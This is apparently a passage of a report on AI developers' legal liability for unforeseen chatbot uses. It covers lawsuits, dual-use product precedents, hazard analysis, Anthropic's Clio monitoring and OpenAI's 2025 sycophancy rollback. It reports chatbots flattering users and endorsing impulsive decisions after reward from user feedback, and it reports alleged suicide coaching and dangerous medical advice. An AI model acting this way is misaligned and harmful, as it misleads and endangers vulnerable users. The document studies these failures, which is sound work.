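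Seeborg's distinction still matters for foreseeability. Soelberg's estate must show that OpenAI should have expected ChatGPT to harm delusional users, while his mother's estate must show that the company should have expected such users to harm other people, a different and probably rarer danger. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania doesn't measure violence. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company also denies that it could have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

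### Suits over medical advice

In 2026 people also began to sue OpenAI over medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he sued in California. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports another man's claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment.

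The most serious of these suits concerns a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the three suits.

OpenAI can again point to its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for tailored medical or legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said the company was openly shifting as much responsibility to users as it could. OpenAI said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would remain useful for understanding legal and health information.

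OpenAI would find it very hard to call health questions unforeseeable, since by January 2026 it had promoted GPT-5 for answering them and launched ChatGPT Health. The company has more to gain by arguing that a particular answer was reasonable, or that the user would have made the same decision without it.

A developer could also describe the use more narrowly, arguing that it expected general questions about epilepsy but not a request to plan someone's withdrawal from a vital drug. That description seems too narrow, because one precaution would cover many similar requests. The developer could train its model not to plan withdrawal from any prescription medicine unless a doctor is involved, and test whether the training worked.

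The parents in the epilepsy suit also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, and Raine's parents make a similar claim about psychotherapy. This argument may avoid the question of foreseeability. If a court accepts it, the court will have to decide whether OpenAI provided a service that the law reserves for licensed people, and what the company expected users to ask would matter less. A coding assistant that started counselling an employee might then violate licensing law even if its vendor had never imagined such a conversation. But legislatures wrote these laws with human practitioners in mind, and it is uncertain whether courts will apply them to general-purpose software.

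### The state suits

State governments have concentrated on what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. They cite encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

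OpenAI has replied that it already has age-appropriate protections and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The suits are less than two months old, and no court appears to have ruled on whether their central claims are valid.

A claim about misleading statements depends less on which uses a maker could foresee. If OpenAI told people that ChatGPT was generally trustworthy and reliable, a state can argue that the promise covered both tax questions and personal confessions, whether or not anyone planned for those uses. Foresight still matters as evidence of what the company knew when it made the promise, and the states point to warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders. The vendor of a coding assistant would be less exposed to such a claim if it had promised only help with code, but it would lose some of that protection if it also advertised the assistant as a companion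 for the working day.

### A chatbot on school laptops

A lawsuit against Google is closer to the programmer's situation than any of the suits against OpenAI. A North Carolina couple allege that Google carelessly introduced a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on laptops that schools issued to students. They say that their 13-year-old daughter became obsessed with the chatbot and that it coached her in a plan for suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case moved to a federal court in California in November 2026. No court has tested the allegations.

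As with the employer's coding assistant, an institution handed out the device for a particular kind of work, so Google might argue that it expected pupils to use Gemini for lessons. But a school laptop gives children access to the chatbot for much of the day, and Google almost certainly knew that the users were children. The couple can argue that this made personal conversations easier to foresee than on a device for adults. That argument would be weaker against an employer's vendor, whose users are adults, though they too may have the tool open all day.

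## Dual-use products and their makers' responsibility

In most lawsuits over chatbots, the user was the person harmed, but a few concern users who attacked other people. Criminals misused ordinary products long before chatbots, and courts and regulators have had to decide what the makers of those products owe the victims.

A dual-use product has legitimate uses but can also be used to cause serious harm. Farmers spread fertiliser on crops, for example, but bombers have made explosives from it. In export law, the term usually refers to goods with both civilian and military uses, but the wider sense suits AI better. General-purpose AI systems are dual-use because they can provide knowledge that is useful to both chemistry students and poisoners.

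Dual use and unplanned use only partly overlap. Using a model to help build a weapon is harmful, but it isn't unplanned if the developer has tested for it. A programmer who mentions suicide to a coding assistant is using the assistant in an unplanned way but doesn't want to harm anybody else. Courts and lawmakers developed the rules for dual-use products with attackers and copyright infringers in mind, so the rules fit some AI cases much better than others.

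### The video recorder and the file-sharing networks

In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued the company because some owners were copying their films and programmes from television. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (Stevens, 1984).

Surveys of several hundred Betamax owners in 1978 found that most mainly recorded programmes to watch once later and then erase. The Court considered this lawful. Sony supplied only the machine, and the evidence showed no contact between it and the owners after the sale. The studios were therefore asking the Court to hold Sony liable merely for selling equipment it should have known some people would misuse. Stevens found no precedent for that in copyright law, so he turned to patent law, which protects the seller of a "staple article", an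 ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. If a patent owner could block such sales, it would control a product the public also needs for other purposes.

Film and music companies later sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software. The facts in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (Souter, 2005) were much worse for the defendants. The film companies' statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted, although the defendants disputed the method. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. A lower court had nevertheless ruled for the defendants, because people could also use the software to share files lawfully and its decentralised design kept the defendants from knowing who was copying what.

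The Supreme Court reversed that decision without settling how much lawful use is enough. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Grokster and StreamCast had encouraged copying from the start, and had answered emails from users who needed help playing copyrighted films. Neither knowledge of the infringement nor ordinary technical support would have made them liable by itself. In a footnote, the Court added that failing to prevent infringement is also not enough if the product has substantial lawful uses and nothing else shows intent.

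By this reasoning, a developer would rarely be held responsible for its users' crimes, because ChatGPT and Claude have far more lawful uses than the Betamax had. A company would lose this protection if, for example, it advertised a model to fraudsters or taught customers how to use it for fraud.

The *Grokster* rule applies less clearly when the instructions come from a model. Justice Souter counted instructions on how to infringe copyright as evidence of a company's purpose, but people at the company had written or approved those instructions. Nobody at OpenAI approves each of ChatGPT's replies, and a reply that contradicts the model's training is poor evidence of what the company wanted. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had tuned a model to go along with violent plans because this kept people talking. Even then, the company might have been indifferent to violence without wanting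 to promote it, and the rule requires purpose.

Both decisions concern when a court may presume that a seller intended its customers' infringement. People who sue over a shooting or a suicide usually claim negligence or defective design, which don't require proof that the developer intended the harm. A developer can cite *Sony* to argue that courts should be careful with useful technology, but the case is not a defence to those claims.

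### The fertiliser cases

Victims of two bombings in the 1990s sued fertiliser makers. Their claims are closer to those against AI companies because they involved negligence, product defects and a crime by someone else.

A bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people in February 1993. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued several fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives and should have warned retailers about suspicious buyers. In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case.

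The court found that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against the attack. The bombers had to process the fertiliser with other ingredients to make a bomb, and a maker may be responsible for harm caused by an altered product only if the alteration was objectively foreseeable. The Port Authority pointed to earlier bombings, including one at an American university in 1970 and others abroad, but the court thought these too scattered to make the attack more than a remote possibility. It also held that the bombers' deliberate acts broke the chain of causation between the manufacturers' conduct and the damage.

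In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertiliser and that one of the bombers had bought eighty 50-pound bags from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled against them in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1998).

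That court focused on causation. Under Oklahoma law, a deliberate crime usually breaks the causal chain unless the defendant should have expected it. A plaintiff can show this by proving that the defendant created a temptation to which a "recognizable percentage" of people would yield, or created one where unusually vicious people were likely to be. The judges thought a large fertiliser bomb was so hard to build that very few people could do it, and they had no reason to think such people frequented the cooperative. They also rejected the claim that the fertiliser was defective, because it was no more dangerous than its ordinary buyers, farmers, would expect.

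An AI developer would cite both decisions, but much of the courts' reasoning depends on facts that don't hold for chatbots. The difficulty of building the bomb helped ICI because it kept the number of potential bombers small. A capable model may reduce that difficulty by explaining the steps and correcting mistakes, which would make the crime easier to foresee. The percentage test also works oddly for a product with a billion weekly users. If one user in ten million were planning an attack, there would be 100 such users, but no court would call that a recognisable percentage.

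### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), names a student, Phoenix Ikner, as the gunman and quotes a few of ChatGPT's replies to him over hundreds of conversations.

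According to the complaint, Ikner used ChatGPT for homework, exercise routines and dating advice. He also told it that he was lonely and depressed, and it advised him to see a therapist. In the month before the attack he asked about earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. He asked how many victims would bring national news coverage and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT named weekday lunchtimes, and the shooting began just before noon on a Thursday. That day he had also asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

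Joshi alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people engaged when it should have refused or interrupted them. She says that the conversations, taken together, would have made any thinking person suspect an attack, and that ChatGPT should have passed them to a human reviewer who could have involved the police. She also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the public. Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* reports that she sued OpenAI for negligence and Ikner for battery and wrongful death.

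OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. The longest replies quoted in the complaint, which are dry summaries of how the media and politicians respond to shootings, fit that description fairly well. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT inflamed Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that violence can bring about change, but these passages are mostly the lawyers' characterisation. The full chat logs may support these claims better.

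OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reports. Other victims have also sued, including Reese Gourley, who survived the attack (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in a motion against three of the suits, OpenAI argued that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

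As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on these motions. Florida's own lawsuit accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the one at the university, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The only reported ruling in that case came in September, when a federal judge returned it to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

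The statement that OpenAI could not have known the plan may mean that no employee had read the conversations. That may well be true, but the company decides which conversations its employees see. Unlike ICI, which had no record of what its eventual customer was thinking, OpenAI had months of messages on its servers and software that could examine them. The argument is stronger if it means that the messages did not reveal a plan. Students have ordinary reasons to ask when a building is busy, and many people ask about school shootings after seeing the news. The pattern is much easier to recognise in hindsight.

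Users who are planning attacks can be hard to detect. Suppose that 100 of a billion weekly users are planning one, and that software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, or about 10,000 people.

1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = about 10,000 false alarms a week

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) = about 0.9% of flagged users planning an attack

A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to have people read 10,000 conversations a week, but it couldn't responsibly report all 10,000 users to the police. These numbers support Joshi's argument that somebody should have reviewed the conversations. They don't establish that a reviewer would have recognised the danger in time or that the police would have stopped the attack, and she would have to prove both if her case rested on the failure to alert anyone.

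Joshi's claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer raises a different causation problem. Ikner could have found the student union's busiest hours in other ways, so a refusal might have changed nothing. OpenAI is in a stronger position on this point than ICI, because nobody could have built the Oklahoma City bomb without the explosive material. Joshi's best response is that months of friendly conversation gave Ikner more than facts, which makes the suit as much about relational drift as about guns.

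### Rules based on purpose

Governments can decide who may have a dangerous product without waiting for a lawsuit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons without banning the chemicals that industry needs. Under its general purpose criterion, in Article II, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons.

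Chlorine shows how the criterion works. Waterworks use it as a disinfectant, and it is not on any of the Convention's lists of chemicals, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody puts it in a shell to poison people. The lists determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. They don't limit the ban, which covers a new poison as soon as somebody makes it for use as a weapon. The condition on types and quantities lets inspectors judge purpose from physical evidence. If a factory holds far more of a chemical than it could use, the stock needs an explanation, even if the owner says it is for a peaceful purpose.

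A similar criterion for AI would prohibit using any system to plan an attack, without listing the systems or the forbidden questions. Wang and colleagues recommend something close to this, arguing that regulation should target use cases and impacts. They point out that rules aimed at the model itself tend to rely on its size or the computing power behind it, which are poor indicators of the harm it might do.

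The criterion gives little guidance on a maker who does not share the criminal's purpose, though. A company that sells chlorine to a waterworks hasn't made a weapon, even if a thief later uses the chlorine as one. For AI, the ban would apply most clearly to a user who plans an attack, and lawmakers would still have to decide what the developer must do.

The European Union places duties on sellers of chemicals that can be used in homemade explosives. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bans the sale of certain substances to the public above set concentrations. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is restricted above 12%. Member states may license private buyers to purchase some of these substances at higher concentrations, up to a second limit. Businesses and farmers can still buy them for their work, but the seller must check a business customer's identity, trade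 and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months.

Other chemicals, such as acetone, are so common that anyone may buy them. Sellers must still report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The regulation lists warning signs, such as a buyer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants unusual quantities or combinations, refuses to show identification or insists on paying in an unusual way. Online marketplaces must also have ways to detect such transactions.

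An AI developer could copy both parts of this system by giving detailed chemical or security information only to people who had shown they needed it for work, and by reporting users whose questions formed a dangerous pattern. Joshi is in effect asking for such reporting. The European rules have the advantage that a shopkeeper knows the warning signs before the sale, whereas a jury would decide years later what OpenAI should have noticed.

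Controls on the original developer may not be enough when other companies can alter the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained not to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A company that adapts the model might override that training. The European rules deal with a similar problem by placing duties on each seller in the supply chain.

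Reporting conversations is also much more intrusive than reporting purchases. A shop assistant sees only what a customer buys and a bank card, while a chatbot company may have a record of someone's illnesses, marriage and worst thoughts. Alarming conversations often have harmless explanations, such as anger, research on terrorism or work on a thriller. Some people would also stop asking for help if they thought the company might call the police. A narrow duty to report credible plans to injure others would be easier to defend than a general duty to report alarming conversations.

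### Why emotional support is different

These rules all assume that somebody wants to do harm with a useful product. The programmer who confides in a coding assistant wants help, or at least company, and may be the only person in danger, so there is no criminal or infringer for the law to pursue.

A maker's argument that somebody else is to blame is weaker when its product's replies allegedly influenced that person's decision. In the fertiliser cases, courts could treat the bombers' choice to kill strangers as the real cause of the deaths. Courts have sometimes treated suicide as an independent act too. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, describes a lawsuit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that he told ChatGPT on his last morning that it was time to end his life, and that it replied with an approving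 farewell. Ayanian expects such cases to depend on causation and on their particular facts.

Rules based on purpose work no better here, because the programmer has no forbidden purpose to detect. Checking who may use the assistant would only shut out the people who need a good answer. Reporting could do harm if the report went to the employer.

A coding assistant also differs from Sony's video recorder because it generates the words that may do the harm. Stevens distinguished Sony from the company in *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), which had filmed *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film for public showing. Kalem had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied a machine that could copy whatever television stations broadcast. The assistant's reply to the programmer is more like Kalem's film. The comparison isn't exact, since Kalem chose to film *Ben Hur* and advertised the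 result, while a developer doesn't choose each reply. But a developer cannot say, as Sony could, that the harmful material came from somebody else.

Developers can also do much more after the sale than Sony could. They can often examine conversations, find bad replies and change the model for every user at once. This kind of control already matters in copyright law. Souter notes that a company can be liable for other people's infringement if it profits from it and declines to use its right to stop it. That doctrine doesn't apply directly to a conversation about suicide, but its reasoning does, because it is fairer to expect a company to prevent harm when it can.

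A developer's control varies between products. It has a great deal of control over a chatbot it runs itself. If it supplies a model to an employer under an agreement not to keep the conversations, it may never see the programmer's message, although it can still test and change the model. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to Sony's position, because it can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them. However, it still made the model that writes the replies, and it could test that model before publication.

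### What broad liability would cost lawful users

Developers can argue that broad liability would take a valuable tool away from lawful users to restrain or protect a few others. Most people who ask about medicines, guns or grief have good reasons, and a company that might pay millions for one bad conversation could refuse to answer any of them. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that regulation may encourage the original developers of models to be too restrictive if it makes them responsible for what others do with those models. The Supreme Court had the same concern in *Grokster* when it said that protecting products with lawful uses leaves "breathing room for innovation".

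If makers are liable for the emotional support their products give, some of the people whom liability is meant to protect could lose that support. The vendor of a coding assistant, fearing liability for any personal conversation, could restrict the assistant to questions about code, and a programmer who sought support would get a standard refusal.

How far the argument goes depends on what a claimant wants the developer to do. The studios in *Sony* wanted to stop the sale of the Betamax or collect royalties on it. Either remedy would have burdened every buyer because of the copying. A rule that made developers liable whenever a conversation preceded a death would have much the same effect on users. But a claimant may ask only that an assistant recognise a suicidal message, respond with care and suggest somewhere to get help. People who use the assistant for programming would lose almost nothing,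 provided it did not interrupt them needlessly.

Precautions against attackers make products less useful to lawful users. A model that won't explain how a shotgun works is less useful to hunters, and one that won't discuss past massacres is less useful to historians. The European limits on hydrogen peroxide inconvenience people who would never build a bomb, and lawmakers accepted that inconvenience for a short list of chemicals. A developer has better grounds for having a model refuse ordinary questions when the possible harm is very large, or when other messages from the same person already suggest an attack.

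## Finding unplanned uses before and after release

A developer can take precautions only against uses it knows about. Before release, it can work out what people are likely to do with a product, and after release, it can look at what they actually do. Makers of medical devices routinely do both, and much of their method would suit a coding assistant.

### Hazard analysis for a coding assistant

ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker starts from the device's intended use but must also consider misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. It then identifies potential sources of harm and the situations that would expose people to them. For each situation, it estimates the severity and likelihood of harm, chooses controls, and checks what risk remains. After the device goes on sale,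 the maker keeps collecting information and revises the analysis. The standard doesn't apply to coding assistants, but a vendor could borrow its steps.

Suppose the vendor of the programmer's assistant puts some engineers, a support manager and a clinician in a room for two days. They start by listing users (professional programmers, students, hobbyists, managers) and settings, such as a quiet office or a bedroom at one in the morning. Then they list what people need, which includes finishing the job but also sleep, money, medicine and somebody to talk to. Finally, they list what the underlying model can do, which is far more than the vendor advertises.

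Four kinds of user, five settings and ten needs give 200 combinations, most of them harmless. The team keeps those where a bad reply could hurt somebody and merges any that a single control would cover. Part of the resulting worksheet might look like this, with illustrative ratings.

| Possible use | What could go wrong | Severity | Likelihood across all users | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
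| a programmer mentions suicide late in a long session | the reply ignores the message or increases the danger | death | near certain, though rare for any one user | train and test replies inside long technical sessions |
| a programmer asks about taking extra stimulant tablets to stay awake | the reply gives a dangerous dose | serious injury | likely | test the model's medical safeguards under the vendor's own instructions |
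| a hobbyist asks for software to run their own insulin pump | the code delivers the wrong dose | death | occasional | teach the assistant to recognise such code and call for independent testing |
| a remote worker confides in the assistant daily for months | the worker comes to rely on it and sees fewer people | uncertain | unknown | test over many sessions and survey users |
| an employee asks how to answer a hostile email | the advice makes the quarrel worse | moderate | very common | ordinary work on the quality of advice |

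The team can break a likelihood into parts and estimate each one. For example, an assistant might have 2 million users, of whom 0.01% mention suicide to it in a year. The team might assume that 5% of the replies are bad and that one in five bad replies leads to serious harm.

2,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2 serious harms a year

Testing can measure the share of bad replies, but the last figure is close to a guess. If better training cut bad replies from 5% to 1%, expected harm would fall by four-fifths whatever the true values of the other numbers, and on the current estimates it would fall to 0.4 cases a year. Sometimes a team can't estimate a probability at all, as with the remote worker. Under ISO 14971, it must still list the possible consequences and consider them when it chooses controls, so it should keep the row.

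The standard also ranks controls. A maker should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings only for the remaining risks. For the assistant, that means training the model to answer well, then perhaps adding software that detects a crisis, and only then telling users that the tool is for code. Many vendors would find the warning easiest. The maker must also check whether a control creates a risk of its own, as an abrupt referral to a crisis line might.

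A worksheet can only cover the uses that the people filling it in think of. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts list the risks of general-purpose AI without explaining how they chose them or how complete the list is. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them. On that view, examining a model alone cannot establish that it is safe, and Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The word "oxymoron" seems too strong, since a model that answers suicidal users better will do so in most of the products built on it. But the system safety view is a good reason for each vendor to repeat the analysis for its own product, because safety also depends on circumstances outside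 the model, such as a user alone in a bedroom or a failing release.

### What NIST and the European Union ask for

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. NIST wants developers to describe who might misuse a model, for what task and with what result, and to estimate before training whether the model will be capable enough to help. It then wants them to measure the risk before release and collect reports of misuse afterwards. These steps resemble those in ISO 14971, but the guidance covers deliberate harm, such as developing weapons or attacking computer networks, and not uses like a programmer turning to a model for comfort.

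The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes somewhat closer. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this risk partly by foreseeable harm to public health or society that can spread at scale. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, using what they know about similar models and past incidents.

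That open-ended search includes harms nobody intends, so a company could list emotional reliance among millions of users as a public health risk. But the company makes that judgement itself, and a few terrible replies from one employer's assistant would hardly count as systemic. A developer can therefore follow both documents without considering what ordinary people might innocently do with a particular product.

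### How Clio finds uses that nobody listed

The European code also encourages companies to keep watching their models after release, including through analysis of logs that protects users' privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this. They wanted to discover "unknown unknowns", uses and risks that no test would reveal because nobody had thought to test for them. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

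1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, and a small, cheap model answers fixed questions about each one, such as what the user wanted and in which language. The answers are called facets. Instructions tell the model to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts one of these answers, usually a one-sentence summary of the request, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A large sample can produce thousands of groups, or clusters.
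3. A larger model reads some summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes any that still contain private information.
4. Clio sorts the clusters into broader categories, which staff can browse as a map or a tree and compare by language, length or other facets.

The clusters in a sample of a million conversations included dream interpretation, traffic modelling and running games of Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety software had been mistaking the combat statistics of the game's monsters for harmful content. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a large developer can't cite cost as a reason not to do it.

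Researchers at Anthropic see the titles, descriptions and counts but not the conversations. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. This is how it caught a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because it knew that its testers could not have foreseen everything.

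To check Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of twenty, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, though that set may have been a poorer test because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. These results are good evidence that Clio can identify what people talk about, but weaker evidence that it can identify how they feel. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the 2024 study never validated questions about users' emotional states.

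### What Clio misses

Clio could lose the programmer's message at several points. Its summaries most often went wrong by leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics, like the programmer's. The summarising model tended to keep the more harmful request, which might help. But Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster, so a session with four hours of debugging and one sentence about suicide would probably be grouped with other debugging sessions. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

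Rare uses are also hard to find. Suppose one coding conversation in 10,000 includes a suicidal message and Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 conversations, too few to keep

500,000 × 0.0001 = 50 conversations, just enough

The larger sample would cost only about $244, but it wouldn't reveal the pattern unless Clio summarised all 50 correctly and put them in the same cluster, which is unlikely. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

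A developer can do better by filtering conversations before analysing them. For its 2025 study of emotional support, Anthropic used a classifier to select the relevant conversations, then analysed those. It then began working with ThroughLine, a company that specialises in online crisis support, to improve how Claude handles such conversations. A filter finds only what somebody has thought to look for, so the hazard worksheet is also useful after release. The developer can use each row to decide what to search for in the logs, such as mentions of self-harm by users of the coding assistant.

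Poor wording can make the answers to such a question misleading. If the question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, so the question needs an explicit option for "nothing notable". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude's users through the tool. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

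The same pilot nearly produced the missing evidence on coding assistants. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, but it was studying how much time the tool saves. Searching a similar sample for personal distress would cost Anthropic a few hundred dollars at most. The results would be better than no evidence, though they would cover only individual subscribers who had agreed to share their data, and someone would first have to check the classifier by hand.

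Harm that builds up over months is harder still to detect, because Clio analyzes conversations, not the people having them. Anthropic found that users' messages became slightly more positive during supportive conversations, but somebody might feel better after every chat and still be lonelier months later. Vecchione and colleagues likewise argue that AI safety checks in general largely miss reliance that deepens over weeks, because they are designed for acute crises and assess one exchange at a time. To detect such harm, a company would have to follow consenting users over time or ask them about their lives.

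### The April 2025 sycophancy rollback

The best-documented case of a developer failing to anticipate problems is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

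OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and user feedback. Developers train such models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

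OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec already discouraged it. Before the launch, some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of that process. The tests it did run looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and went ahead with the launch.

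That trial could not have settled the question. A person who wants to quit a job in a rage may well prefer the chatbot that says go ahead, so a measure of what people like will tend to count this kind of failure as a success. In OpenAI's defence, experienced testers probably often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped every launch for that reason would release very little. But before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have spent a week writing a few hundred conversations in which users proposed bad ideas, and counted how often each version agreed.

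OpenAI had therefore foreseen the flattery but had not connected it with a use. It wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus. If OpenAI had filled in a hazard worksheet with a row for personal advice, it would have seen flattery as a safety problem rather than a matter of tone.

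Afterwards the company promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when quantitative results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### Testing for emotional reliance before release

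About six months later, in October 2025, OpenAI decided to test every new model for emotional reliance, its term for signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. To build the test, OpenAI defined the harm, estimated how often it occurred, showed its definitions to outside clinicians, retrained the model and measured again, much as a device maker would. The test is narrower than the definition. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, it checks that the model's replies don't violate the company's policies on unhealthy attachment.

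OpenAI's automated grader judged that 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations met the standard, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians who reviewed a separate set of replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The 97% score mainly measures how well the model follows OpenAI's written definitions. It can't mean that clinicians would approve of nearly every reply, because they agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the replies they rated across the mental health tests.

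OpenAI's own comparisons suggest that the results have since improved. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations with challenging prompts. Astra also improved on all six subjects in a separate set of tests for users under 18, which also cover emotional reliance. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI selects hard cases for these tests and warns that the scores don't show how often such failures happen in normal use.

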